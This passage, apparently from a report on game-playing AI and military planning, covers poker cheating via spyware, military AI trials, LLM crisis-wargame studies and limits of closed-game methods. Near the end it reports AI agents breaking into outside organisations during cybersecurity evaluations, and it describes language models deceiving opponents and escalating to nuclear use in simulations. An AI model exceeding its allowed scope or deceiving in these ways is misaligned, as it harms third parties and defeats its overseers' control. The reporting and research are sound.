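CoinPoker's handling of the case shows that a site could act on the evidence of play alone. Its spokesman, Mario Mosböck, said the site learned the player's identity in a video interview in February 2025 and warned Americas Cardroom but got no answer. Patrick Howard, who runs a poker coaching company, had sent GGPoker an analysis of the suspicious account's results. According to Infobae, GGPoker told him after the case became public that it had lacked conclusive proof at the time. GGPoker later said it had traced the suspect's money to a Coinbase account and asked the cryptocurrency exchange to restrict the account.

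Americas Cardroom (2026) reviewed more than two million hands from players whose computers had MeshAgent, including about 200,000 that the suspect had played. It found no evidence that anyone had used knowledge of hidden cards on its network. It said it closed the suspect's account because of broader information, some of it from other operators. On 18 October it told customers there would be no refunds.

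This finding deserves some weight because the company has every player's cards and outsiders don't. But the company didn't explain in its press release what the review looked for or how it would have recognised a superuser. Over 200,000 hands, the standard error of a win rate is about 2.2 big blinds per 100 hands, so the site had enough data to tell whether the suspect's results were extraordinary, but it did not publish those results. The most useful comparison would be between his decisions against players with the spyware and those against everyone else. If he could see cards, he should have done much better against the first group.

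Americas Cardroom also had a financial reason to find nothing, since compromised games would have meant refunds. Its finding is hard to reconcile with Alex's 11 screen captures, all taken while he was playing there. The finding and the captures could both be true if someone watched his screen but made little use of it, though it would be odd to do that for five months. The evidence that someone spied on Alex is much stronger than the published evidence on how much the spying affected each game. WolfSec has filed a complaint with the FBI, which has not confirmed receiving it.

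### New rules and fewer outside checks

GGPoker's new rules ban third-party programs and add checks for abnormal win rates. Americas Cardroom's ScreenShield blocks some kinds of screen capture and screen sharing at the table. The company planned to turn it on for everyone from 4 November 2026, though players who stream their games or work with a coach can switch it off. The company was also considering a ban on third-party software. Howard, quoted by CzechCrunch, argues that sites should be responsible for catching cheats, rather than players.

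A ban on third-party programs would have blocked the method this attacker used, but it would not stop players from using a solver on a separate computer. It would also rule out the tracking programs that players use to record their hands, and those records helped Alex connect the screen captures to one opponent. Outside groups such as MTT Database Review need large collections of hands to look for bots, and Shortgo points out that new restrictions on tracking software would make such collections harder to assemble. Shortgo suggests giving accredited researchers read-only access to the sites' records, so that players would not have to rely on a company's review of its own games.

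## Carrying game methods into military trials, 2016–2026

The US armed forces have paid researchers to bring game-playing methods into military planning, and have tested other AI systems in simulated and real flight. They have done this even though armies face opponents who spy, lie and break rules, with no outside authority to limit their moves. In online poker, the site sets the rules that keep cards hidden and tries to enforce those rules.

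### Sandholm's case for military games

Tuomas Sandholm, whose group at Carnegie Mellon built Claudico, Libratus and Pluribus, founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt the group's methods for government use. In the abstract of an Air Force contract, listed in HigherGov's *FA864921C0006*, the company argued that most military settings are games with hidden information but that planners do not treat them that way. It said planners rely on simulations, tabletop exercises or "gut feel" and explore few of the strategies open to either side.

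Suppose Blue has to send convoys along a coast road or a mountain road, and Red can ambush only one of the two. An ambush destroys ten trucks on the coast and five in the mountains. A planner who expects Red to watch the coast sends every convoy through the mountains, and loses five trucks per convoy once Red notices. If Blue instead picks the road at random, taking the coast a third of the time, it loses an average of 3⅓ trucks per convoy wherever Red waits, because 1/3 × 10 = 2/3 × 5. This equilibrium strategy doesn't require Blue to predict what Red will do.

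Blue still needs accurate loss estimates. If an ambush in the mountains actually destroys ten trucks, Red can wait there every time and destroy an average of 6⅔, whereas an even split between the roads would have limited the average loss to five. Poker's rules specify the payoffs, but a military planner has to estimate them.

In August 2018 the Army gave Strategy Robot a two-year contract worth up to $10 million, according to a WIRED article on the website of CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. The Air Force contract paid another $2.7 million between December 2020 and August 2022. It extended the company's work on a planning problem for the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officer, which had begun in November 2018. Sandholm also won a five-year, $3 million Defense Department fellowship for basic research on game solving, according to Carnegie Mellon University's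 *DOD Selects Sandholm for Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellows*.

The basic research is public, including the papers on Libratus, Pluribus and the fog-of-war chess program Obscuro, but the military results are not. Sandholm said his approach could handle decisions such as where to place military units but declined to discuss specific projects, according to iHLS's *New Poker Partner for US Military*. Carnegie Mellon University has written that Strategy Robot "develops and fields" products for defence and intelligence, including some for exploiting opponents. The word "fields" suggests somebody uses them, but no public source seems to name a user, describe the game the software solved or report how well its plans worked.

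In May 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to propose a planning program based on game theory. Sweetspot's *Game-Theoretic AI for Robust Course of Action (COA) Generation and Wargaming* (2026) lists a deadline of 24 June and requires applicants to already have a working prototype with measured results against expert human teams. G2Xchange carries a longer text of what appears to be the same invitation. The program must use self-play in a detailed simulator to approximate a Nash equilibrium in large zero-sum games with hidden information. Its most important test is to defeat experienced red teams, the officers who play the enemy in an exercise.

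Other requirements would rule out some of the programs in earlier sections. The strategies must consist of separate parts that a commander can understand, not come from one large neural network like those of the Stratego program DeepNash. The software should also run on ordinary processors and have a usable plan ready whenever someone stops the calculation. The invitation keeps two important features of a closed game: a simulator that contains the rules, and payoffs that sum to zero. Real wars often aren't zero-sum, since both sides can lose from the same escalation.

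Other companies besides Sandholm's work in this field. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid Northrop Grumman to apply AI to commercial-style war games under its Gamebreaker programme, according to Defense Daily's *DARPA Awards Northrop Grumman for AI Work Under Gamebreaker Program*. Charles River Analytics announced a $9.9 million DARPA contract for software that uses strategic games to help plan complex operations. The company says an earlier $4 million phase was a success, but its own announcement is weak evidence of that.

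### Dogfights in a simulator and in the air

Some results from simulated air combat are public. An early program, ALPHA, beat the retired Air Force colonel Gene Lee in a simulator, the University of Cincinnati announced in 2016. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s. Johns Hopkins APL, which hosted the final on 20 August 2020, reports that the program from Heron Systems, a small defence contractor, beat an experienced F-16 pilot, identified only by his call sign, Banger, by five rounds to none.

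If the two were evenly matched, the program would win 5–0 about one time in 32, so the score alone is fairly good evidence that it was better under these conditions. The way it won is more convincing, because Banger never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity, even though he had watched the program's earlier fights and tried evasive manoeuvres. Heron's program had 213 kills and 16 losses against the other programs.

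The conditions suited Heron's program. Aviation Week's *DARPA* reports that it received perfect information about the state of both aircraft. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset and steered with a joystick, so he probably had to judge by eye much of what the program received as exact numbers. Fortune (2020) lists more accurate aim among the program's strengths, which fits that difference. AlphaStar's early version also had an advantage in what it could see, but it still had to deal with fog of war. Heron's program knew its opponent's present position, though it had to cope with the opponent's next manoeuvre.

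The trials therefore provide little evidence about acting on hidden information. They kept most other features of a closed game, with one opponent, two open-source models of the same aircraft, and a fixed number of rounds. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the programme, told Fortune, "We pilots never trust anything that's in simulation and modeling alone."

DARPA (2020) planned to move from the simulator to real aircraft, and did so with the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a computer can fly. AI programs first controlled it in December 2022. In September 2023 it flew practice dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, as DARPA disclosed in April 2024. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights.

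The developers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which suggests that simulator training was a good start but left a lot to correct in the air. The flights are strong evidence that a learned program can control a real fighter at close range without breaking safety rules. Officials declined to say who won, so there is no evidence from these flights that the program beats human pilots. The organisers also chose the opponent, the airspace and the rules of engagement, and a real enemy would not accept the safety limits that made the flights possible.

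### Software that proposes battle plans

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) in Las Vegas. Software companies had about two weeks to build tools for battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Six companies and an in-house team took part in the second and third experiments.

The table lists the results the Air Force released. A course of action is a plan for meeting a commander's aim, such as which aircraft should strike a target and by which route.

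| Experiment | Software's task | Speed | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible and desirable against a target or other object | Decisions about seven times as fast | No more mistakes than people |
| Second, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, against 3 in 16 minutes for people | "On par" with people; one tool 70% valid |
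| Third, September 2025 | Propose full courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Best tool 97% workable, against 48% for people |

The second experiment shows why speed and quality need separate measures. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used the figures in the table to calculate that the software was 400 times as fast as humans. But Major General Robert Claude, who helped lead the project, said that not all its plans would work. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports one of his examples, in which a plan paired a target with an infrared weapon without allowing for cloud. An error like that is much easier to miss than an absurd one.

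Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, reports that two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, an officer would have to find the 90 bad ones for each problem. According to the account, one change to the tool with 70% valid solutions would have raised that rate above 90%, but nobody reported testing the change.

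In the third experiment, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain competed with the software on unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship that was adrift. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a gap of 49 percentage points. With only 25 plans on each side, the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points. The doubts concern the comparison itself, and the project's director, Colonel John Ohlund, raised several of them with Breaking Defense:

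- The organisers deliberately took the operators outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
- Both sides received about 20 pages of documents, including tables of how likely each weapon was to work. People forgot or misremembered them under stress, while the best software kept every figure.
- The company behind the 97% tool had cleaned the data and rewritten the briefing in a form the software could use. The Air Force did not publish the other tools' scores, so the table compares the best program with people in general.

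The Air Force judged the plans itself. It has not published the judges' names, the number of plans they rated, or whether they knew which plans came from software. A service that wants such tools has an interest in good results, so a blind rating by outside officers would be more convincing. Ohlund also said that no tool was ready for use and that proposing courses of action was one of the 13 steps in producing a plan.

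A rating of "workable" also doesn't show that a plan would win. The published accounts describe no enemy who saw or guessed a plan and responded to it. PokerBench, the test made up of solved poker situations, had a similar weakness. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the organisers also supplied the problems, the weapon data and a one-hour limit, and they added weather by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The operators and the software faced uncertainty, but within a situation that the organisers had defined.

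In May 2026 the Air Force ran an exercise linking three kinds of tool, which identified objects, matched weapons or other capabilities to them, and proposed courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reports that one officer said his team finished five or six tasks in the time it had needed for one, but that the analysis was still under way. Linking tools makes errors add up. If each of three steps were right 97% of the time and their errors were independent, the chain would be right about 91% of the time. If each step were right 70% of the time, that would fall to about 34%.

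In Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Ohlund says that a later experiment in 2026 "focused on game theory", with ambiguous problems in which operators had to weigh trade-offs. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the experiment. But Henley gives no figures for the quality of the plans and does not say whether any software calculated an equilibrium.

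### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have studied how general-purpose language models, which do not calculate an equilibrium, make decisions in simulated international crises.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) gave a language model control of eight fictional countries for 14 turns. On each turn, the countries could send each other private messages and choose from 27 kinds of action, from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another model described the consequences. They tested five models in three scenarios (a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times, for 150 runs in all.

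All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up their arms, but nuclear attacks were rare. The most violent and erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, which companies would be unlikely to deploy. Ten runs are also too few to rule out rare disasters, since a model that never launched a nuclear weapon in ten runs might still do so in as many as a quarter of runs if tested many more times.

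The same model played all eight countries, so it faced only copies of itself. The Diplomacy program DORA showed that how a program behaves with copies of itself can be a poor guide to how it behaves with other players. The study also had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, who played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, with language models simulating the same teams. The models and the people largely agreed at a general level but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The models' behaviour also varied from one model to another and depended on whether the model decided for the team directly or first wrote out a discussion between the players.

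Those invented discussions were unnaturally harmonious. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants models to stand in for particular human leaders. The comparison is good evidence that the models of the time did not reproduce expert behaviour closely, but it doesn't show that the experts' choices were better, since nobody knows how the fictional crisis would have ended.

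Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides announced their intentions and chose an action, so a model could say one thing and do another. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

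At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon, a smaller weapon meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games, but all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in or withdrew, though models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply. The models also tried to deceive each other, as Cicero sometimes did in Diplomacy.

Chance is a poor explanation for 20 games out of 21, at least for these three models and rules. But the rules may explain a lot. Payne's scenarios began in a crisis, offered several kinds of nuclear action and included accidents that made some actions more violent than the model had chosen. No cities were at stake, and no humans played the same game. GPT-5.2's results also depended strongly on the time limit. It lost all its open-ended games but won three quarters of those with a deadline.

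In this closed game, knowing which turn was last changed a player's behaviour, but real crises usually have no known final turn. All three studies also gave the players a fixed set of actions, and the researchers or their software decided the consequences. The studies are better evidence that results depend on the model and the set-up than they are of how often an AI adviser would recommend nuclear war.

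### What has carried over

Flight control has moved furthest from the simulator, since learned programs have flown the X-62A against a piloted aircraft. Software can also draft military options much faster than people can, and in the third DASH experiment the best tool made fewer errors than operators working on unfamiliar problems. Neither achievement needed a strategy that still works even when the opponent knows it, which is the part of the poker methods that Sandholm's case depends on.

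As of October 2026, no public report appears to show equilibrium-finding software beating experienced officers in a two-sided military exercise, measure how much a well-prepared enemy could gain against the software's plans, or document a commander relying on it in a real operation. Secret results may exist, and armed forces have reasons to hide both successes and failures, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence either way.

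A convincing test would let a human red team study the software's plans and play against them repeatedly, as poker professionals did with Libratus. The Pentagon's 2026 invitation asks for measured results against expert teams, so some applicants may already have run a similar test.

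## Fixed rules and opponents who change the game

An officer playing the enemy in a military exercise can look for a better plan within its rules, but a real enemy can also do something the designers never thought of. Writers on war, economics and statistics made versions of this point before programs began to beat professionals at poker, and most used games to explain it.

### Cards, small worlds and burnt bridges

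The poker program Cepheus plays one form of the game almost perfectly by calculation alone. This makes cards a poor example for the point the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz made in *On War*, where he compared war to a game of cards to explain why a commander has to act on guesses and luck and can't rely on mathematics.

His idea of friction has lasted better. Friction is everything that makes real war differ from war on paper. For example, fog can stop a report from reaching the general, or rain can turn a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. In poker, by contrast, a bet always goes through in the amount the player chose.

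In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure the odds, from uncertainty, where they cannot. A champagne maker knows that a steady share of the bottles will burst, so breakage is an ordinary cost of business. The hidden cards in poker are a risk in this sense, because anyone can work out the odds of the deal. Nobody can work out in advance how often a stranger will bluff, but an equilibrium strategy limits the loss however often the stranger does, provided both players take only actions that the rules allow.

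The statistician Leonard Savage set a similar limit on his theory of rational choice in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He meant it for "small worlds", in which a person can list every relevant state of the world and the result of every choice. Outside them, he thought, people have to deal with some problems as they come up, and he doubted that anyone could plan even a picnic or a game of chess completely in advance. Chess programs now play far better than people without examining every line of play, so even a very large world can be manageable. A picnic is harder to plan because nobody has a complete list of what could go wrong.

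In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling studied moves that change the game. A commander might burn the bridge behind his army to show the enemy that he cannot retreat. Suppose Ann's army holds an island and Ben is deciding whether to attack. If he attacks and she retreats, he gains 1 and she loses 1. If he attacks and she fights, each loses 2. Ben expects her to retreat because she would lose less that way, so he attacks. But if she burns the bridge first, he expects a fight and stays home, and she loses nothing.

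Ann does better because she has given up an option. This is impossible in a two-player zero-sum game, where having fewer options never raises the amount a player can guarantee. Libratus and Ataraxos therefore had no use for such moves, but there are many of them in a war that both sides can lose. A modeller who thinks of burning the bridge can add it to Ann's list of actions and solve the larger game in the usual way, but this doesn't work for moves that nobody thinks to add.

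In *The Black Swan* (2007), Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, coined the term "ludic fallacy" for the mistake of treating real uncertainty like the uncertainty in a game. His example is a casino that had its gambling risks well under control. Its largest losses, or near-losses, came from elsewhere, including one after a tiger attacked a star performer. The casino's calculations about roulette were correct, but they covered only part of what could ruin it.

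### Judgment, data and the choice of problem

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) apply the objection to military AI. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action, where judgment means deciding what each outcome is worth. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and sound judgment. They expect computers to do best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people where data are sparse and goals are disputed, as in strategy. Automating decisions with clear goals but sparse data is dangerous. An automated weapon, for example, may identify the wrong target with high confidence and fire.

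A poker program doesn't have to judge what outcomes are worth, because the rules fix the value of a chip. Its opponent also cannot go outside the game to attack its data. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) expect that if AI becomes good at solving a military problem, the enemy will try to change the problem, for example by using tactics that are hard to detect, feeding the system false data or dividing a country from its allies. They conclude that AI will make people more important in war. They rely on economic reasoning and historical parallels, because few forces with such systems have fought forces without them.

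*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) traces the difference to institutions. Commercial AI relies on shared technical standards, steady supplies of data and agreements that courts will enforce, whereas no court makes an enemy keep its word. The article examines eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning and finds that war easily meets only one, a tolerance for error. Another is that the task should not need wide background knowledge or common sense. This is less of an obstacle than it was, because the forecasting systems of 2026 draw on a great deal of background knowledge.

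The article also revives a dispute from the 1980s. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. He argued that the software had to make assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, and that the enemy could change some of them on the day of battle. Software designed for the assumed missiles would then not suit the ones it faced.

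Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue that the obstacle to AI command is logical, so no amount of data or computing power will remove it. Machine learning relies on induction, which infers a general pattern from many cases, but command requires abduction, which looks for the best explanation of a few puzzling facts. A commander who sees enemy trucks leave at night has to decide whether the enemy is retreating, moving to another sector or attempting a trick, and may know of no similar case.

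This claim is too strong for current systems. In the MeshAgent case, Claude inferred from leftover display errors that someone had been watching a poker player's screen, which looks very much like abduction. But the spy had not planted those errors to mislead anyone, whereas an enemy commander would send the trucks out to suggest the wrong explanation.

In their notes, Hunter and Bowen call undecidability the biggest hurdle. They cite a proof that cards in Magic: The Gathering can be combined to carry out any computation, which means no general method can determine how every possible game will end. Fixed rules therefore don't guarantee a solution, but this has little bearing on who would win a war, because people play Magic well without such a method and a program could do the same.

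Some officers and analysts draw the opposite lesson. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence website, argues that advanced AI should shape operational and strategic decisions even though people often won't understand its most decisive advice. Libratus makes this view appealing, because it made bets that surprised professional poker players and won. Players could see from the chips it won that those bets were good, but a commander given a baffling plan cannot easily tell whether it is brilliant or the result of a missing assumption.

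### The objection as an argument

The objection is easier to test when its parts are separate. It holds that programs have beaten strong players at games that meet five conditions:

1. Listed actions: the rules settle every action that each side can take.
2. Known payoffs: everyone knows what each outcome is worth to every player.
3. Known players: everyone knows who is taking part and on which side.
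4. Enforced rules: someone or something outside the game prevents any other action.
5. A defined end: the game stops at a point that the rules set, and the score is then final.

Two more premises complete the argument:

6. The programs' methods depend on these conditions.
7. Real conflicts break at least some of them.

Victories in games are weak evidence about real conflict. This does not mean that the programs would lose a real conflict, or that people would do better.

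Real conflicts break some of these conditions. The convoys in the previous section show how the methods depend on one of them, that every possible action is listed in advance. Blue's mixture of the two roads held its average loss to 3⅓ trucks per convoy wherever Red waited. Suppose Red instead attacks the depot where both roads begin, which was not a listed action, and destroys eight trucks per convoy. Blue's mixture is still the best way to choose a road, but it no longer holds the average loss to 3⅓ trucks.

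Suppose also that Blue could prevent the attack by posting guards at the depot, which would use resources worth one truck per convoy. Red would go back to the roads, and Blue would lose 4⅓ trucks per convoy in all. The guards reduce Blue's loss from 8 trucks to 4⅓ if Red can attack the depot, but raise it from 3⅓ to 4⅓ if Red can't. They lower Blue's average loss when the chance that Red can attack the depot is above about 21%, because 1 ÷ (8 − 3⅓) ≈ 0.21.

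A poker program never needs a number like this, because the rules define what an opponent can do. Blue's planner has to guess it, which is uncertainty in Knight's sense. A planner who never thought of the depot would not make the guess, and the software would report a guaranteed loss of 3⅓ trucks with no sign that anything was missing.

The table shows how far each condition held for five of the programs.

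| Condition | Libratus | Pluribus | AlphaStar | Cicero | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed actions | Held | Held | Partly relaxed: far too many to examine one by one | Relaxed: any message in English | Held |
| Known payoffs | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |
| Known players | Held | Partly relaxed: five opponents, but no alliances | Held | Relaxed: seven players and shifting alliances | Held |
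| Enforced rules | Held | Held | Held | Relaxed: nobody enforced promises | Held |
| A defined end | Held | Held | Held | Held | Held |

Only Cicero fully relaxed any of the conditions, and even its planner chose only among orders, which the rules did define.

None of the five had to cope with uncertain payoffs. A Marine Corps University article, *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, retells an old and probably invented story about what can go wrong. People fed a computer all their data on the Vietnam War, asked when they would win and went home for the weekend. They returned to find a card that said, "You won in 1965." The story illustrates how a program can be right about everything it was given to measure and still miss what decides a war.

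### Eight Marines and a detector

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon policy analyst, describes a real case of an unlisted move in his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). DARPA had developed a system to recognise people approaching a squad of soldiers in a city, and Marines fooled it by hiding in a cardboard box. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account, which came from Phil Root, a senior DARPA official.

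For six days, a squad of Marines walked around in front of the detection system to provide its training data. On the seventh day, they played a game against it. According to Business Insider, the system was on a robot in the middle of a traffic circle. Any Marine who touched the robot without being detected would win.

All eight Marines evaded the detector. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two more hid under a cardboard box, and Root could hear them giggling the whole way. One held up a fir tree he had stripped. A detector that caught half of such attempts would miss eight independent ones in a row about once in 256 tries. Each pair moved together, so it is fairer to count six attempts. The chance is then one in 64, so luck is a poor explanation for the result.

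The system was trained on examples of people walking, none of whom rolled or wore a box. Scharre calls this distributional shift, meaning that a system trained on one set of data is used on different data. A person who sees a moving cardboard box can ask what is moving it, but the detector could only check whether what it saw resembled the people in its training data.

The Marines broke no rule, since the game allowed any approach, but the six days of walking covered far fewer approaches than were legal. The ring attack on KataGo worked in a similar way, although Go is a closed game. A program can therefore fail against unfamiliar moves even when all five conditions hold, so the closed-game argument doesn't fully explain why programs fail. The MeshAgent spy, by contrast, broke the rule that keeps cards hidden, and more practice at legal poker would not have helped his victims.

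DARPA could have added somersaults and boxes to the training data, but the next squad might have tried something else. After KataGo's developers trained it on rings, opponents found other ways to beat it. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test does not show what AI could do by 2023, and six days of data from one squad is very little by current standards. A detector trained on millions of varied images might well recognise a person in mid-somersault. It would recognise more tricks, but an opponent would still have a reason to look for one it missed.

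### Four replies

Researchers have learned to handle larger closed games much faster than open ones. Cicero relaxed three of the conditions in the table in 2022, and Ataraxos, which came later, relaxed none. Ataraxos did make progress in handling an enormous amount of hidden information, but Stratego pieces can still be arranged in only a fixed number of ways. The table therefore does not support the view, held by some people, that each generation of programs has relaxed a condition and the rest will go in time.

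General-purpose language models are a better example for this reply, because they don't have to start with a list of actions. *Policy Roundtable*, a discussion of AI and international security, observed that game programs could not transfer what they learned in one game to another. Language models have partly overcome that limit, since the same model can play poker, lie at Werewolf and forecast oil prices. But they are weaker players, and the best of them still lost to a dedicated poker program. Their success at forecasting came on questions where no opponent was trying to mislead them.

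Another article in War on the Rocks gives a more careful version of the reply. It concedes that the algorithms and tactics from poker, StarCraft and Dota would not carry over to combat, but argues that the programs' speed, precision, coordination and calculated risk-taking should matter there. The X-62A's practice dogfights support this for flying. But these skills help a side carry out a plan, and the objection is about plans based on the wrong list of enemy actions. A program can fail even at close range. Hunter and Bowen cite Goldfarb and Lindsay, who criticized DARPA's simulated dogfights and noted that a simpler threat fooled the AI after it had become used to complicated ones.

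A second reply is that real conflicts have rules too. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* concedes that every war has some constraints, because geography, shared infrastructure and common practices limit what both sides do. Even the enemies in the two world wars coordinated on some matters. Some military problems are therefore nearly closed, since an incoming missile has to obey physics and a convoy has to use existing roads.

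This reply weakens the premise that real conflicts break the conditions, at least for narrow tasks. It works less well over time, because a program's success gives the enemy a reason to move the fight elsewhere. Scharre (2015), in *Future of Warfare*, told a Senate committee that militaries compete in a cycle of innovations and countermeasures. In the convoy example, Red will stay on the roads only if the drawbacks of attacking the depot outweigh the value of the 4⅔ extra trucks it would destroy there. Similarly, poker players follow the rules because a casino can throw them out, but some online players have decided that cheating was worth the risk.

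The strongest of the four replies is that people also meet unlisted moves and often fail. The objection is a reason to prefer human planners only if they cope better. *War Is from Mars* itself points out that when a war breaks out, at least one side has probably misjudged the balance of power or interests, because otherwise both would have preferred a deal. The poker professionals who grew suspicious of the MeshAgent spy thought the spy was using a solver, not hacking. Nobody seems to have run the Marines' game against human sentries who had never seen the trick, so we don't know how much better people would have done.

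People still have two advantages. They can often understand a trick after seeing it once, as Kellin Pelrine showed when he learned the ring attack and used it against other Go programs. The people in a squad also don't make all their mistakes together. Suppose an intruder has to pass ten sentries, each with a 30% chance of missing a given trick. If the sentries judge independently, the trick works on all ten about once in 170,000 attempts. If they are ten copies of the same detector in the same conditions, they all miss it or all catch it, so the intruder gets through 30% of the time.

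Real sentries share training and habits, so their mistakes are not fully independent. But the example shows why an average error rate is a poor basis for comparing people with software. Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint* raises the same worry about the US Army, which wants to leave decisions to commanders on the spot and also expects AI to inform every one of them. If the commanders all consult the same system, the Army will have centralised its judgment in "an imperfect model".

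AI systems can also act outside the rules. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation published in August by the research organisation METR. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. An agent that can use a computer has far more options than a poker program, which can only fold, call or raise.

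The incidents do not answer the objection, though. The objection is about how a program copes when an opponent does something unforeseen, and an agent that does unforeseen things itself may be no better at noticing them in others. The agents also did not go outside the rules on their developers' behalf, as a commander might when he burns a bridge. The developers wrongly believed that they had set up a closed test. An army that used such agents would have to watch for unforeseen moves by its own software as well as by the enemy.

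## Simulated practice and contests fought only once

Most of these programs played a huge number of practice games before playing against people, and their matches usually lasted long enough for a small advantage to add up. An army cannot rehearse a war millions of times, and it may fight a particular enemy only once. These differences would matter even if a war had fixed rules.

### How much practice the programs had

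The table compares the practice behind five programs with what one person could fit into a career of playing ten hours a day, every day, for 20 years. That is 73,000 hours, or about eight years of nonstop play. The comparison is based on an assumed pace of 200 hands of poker an hour and half an hour for a game of Stratego.

| Program | Practice | One person's career |
|---|---|---|
| Libratus | 15 million core-hours over two months | 15 million hands |
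| Pluribus | 12,400 core-hours over eight days | 15 million hands |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 version | Up to 200 years of play for each agent, over 14 days | 8 years |
| OpenAI Five | 45,000 years of play over ten months | 8 years |
| Ataraxos | 163 million games over a week | 146,000 games |

The figures for Libratus, from Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess*, measure computing time, not hands. If each core had simulated only ten hands a second, Pluribus would have played about 450 million hands, or 30 careers' worth. Even a count of hands would understate Pluribus's practice, because Brown and Sandholm's form of CFR also explored other actions a player could have taken in each simulated hand, and a person can't replay a hand that way.

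People learn far more from each game than these programs do. OpenAI's Greg Brockman estimates that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours of play to become a Dota 2 professional, according to a copy of a report from The Verge. The higher figure is about 2.3 years of nonstop play, and OpenAI Five played about 20,000 times that amount.

More practice made OpenAI Five stronger. The program had played about 10,000 years of Dota 2 when it lost its matches in August 2018, and it beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI attributes the difference to eight times as much training computation.

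### Why practice needs a fast and exact simulator

Ataraxos's practice games contained 208 billion moves. At three seconds a move, they would take about 20,000 years to play. Sokota and colleagues designed their simulator to make roughly 10 million moves a second, so it could play them all in about six hours. Choosing the moves and learning from them took most of the week of training.

Games with more detail are slower to simulate. In 2018, OpenAI Five played 180 years of games a day, equivalent to about 66,000 games running nonstop at normal speed. This took 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics processors. The simulator for the much simpler Generals.io reaches 42.8 million turns a second on one graphics processor when both players move at random. Playing that many turns on the public site would take about eight months.

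The simulator also has to be accurate, because extra practice doesn't correct its mistakes. Suppose plan A really works 52% of the time and plan B 50%, but a fault in the simulator makes plan B work 55% of the time in simulation. After 100 simulated trials of each, a program could easily pick either plan, but after a million it would almost certainly pick plan B, the worse one.

Small rules can matter in simulated practice. Competitive Stratego limits how long a player may keep chasing an enemy piece, so Sokota and colleagues built that limit into their simulator. Without it, a program might have learned to rely on chases that the rules forbid.

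Straka and colleagues could check their Generals.io simulator against the site's own engine. A wrong rule would cause a mismatch within a few turns, and the error would then compound. A war simulator has no such engine to check against. Historians may know where the armies were on a given day, but they seldom know everything that both sides had and knew, and they can't see what would have happened if a general had chosen differently.

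### Learning the rules or needing less play

Some researchers have tried to build programs that don't need to be given the rules. Kubíček and Lisý's program, LAMIR, learns a model of the game from complete records of play. One part of the model turns what a player knows into a short list of numbers. Another predicts how both players' lists will change after their next moves, what each side will win and whether the game will end. A third predicts which moves are legal. The program also groups similar situations so that there are few enough for CFR to handle.

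After only 3 million training games, LAMIR beat a program that doesn't plan at versions of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. But LAMIR needed a simulator during training that produced complete games, including what each player knew at every step. Kubíček and Lisý also left out games with chance events, such as a shuffled deck. Their result is good evidence that a program can plan without being given the rules, but not that it can learn to do so from the incomplete records of a real conflict.

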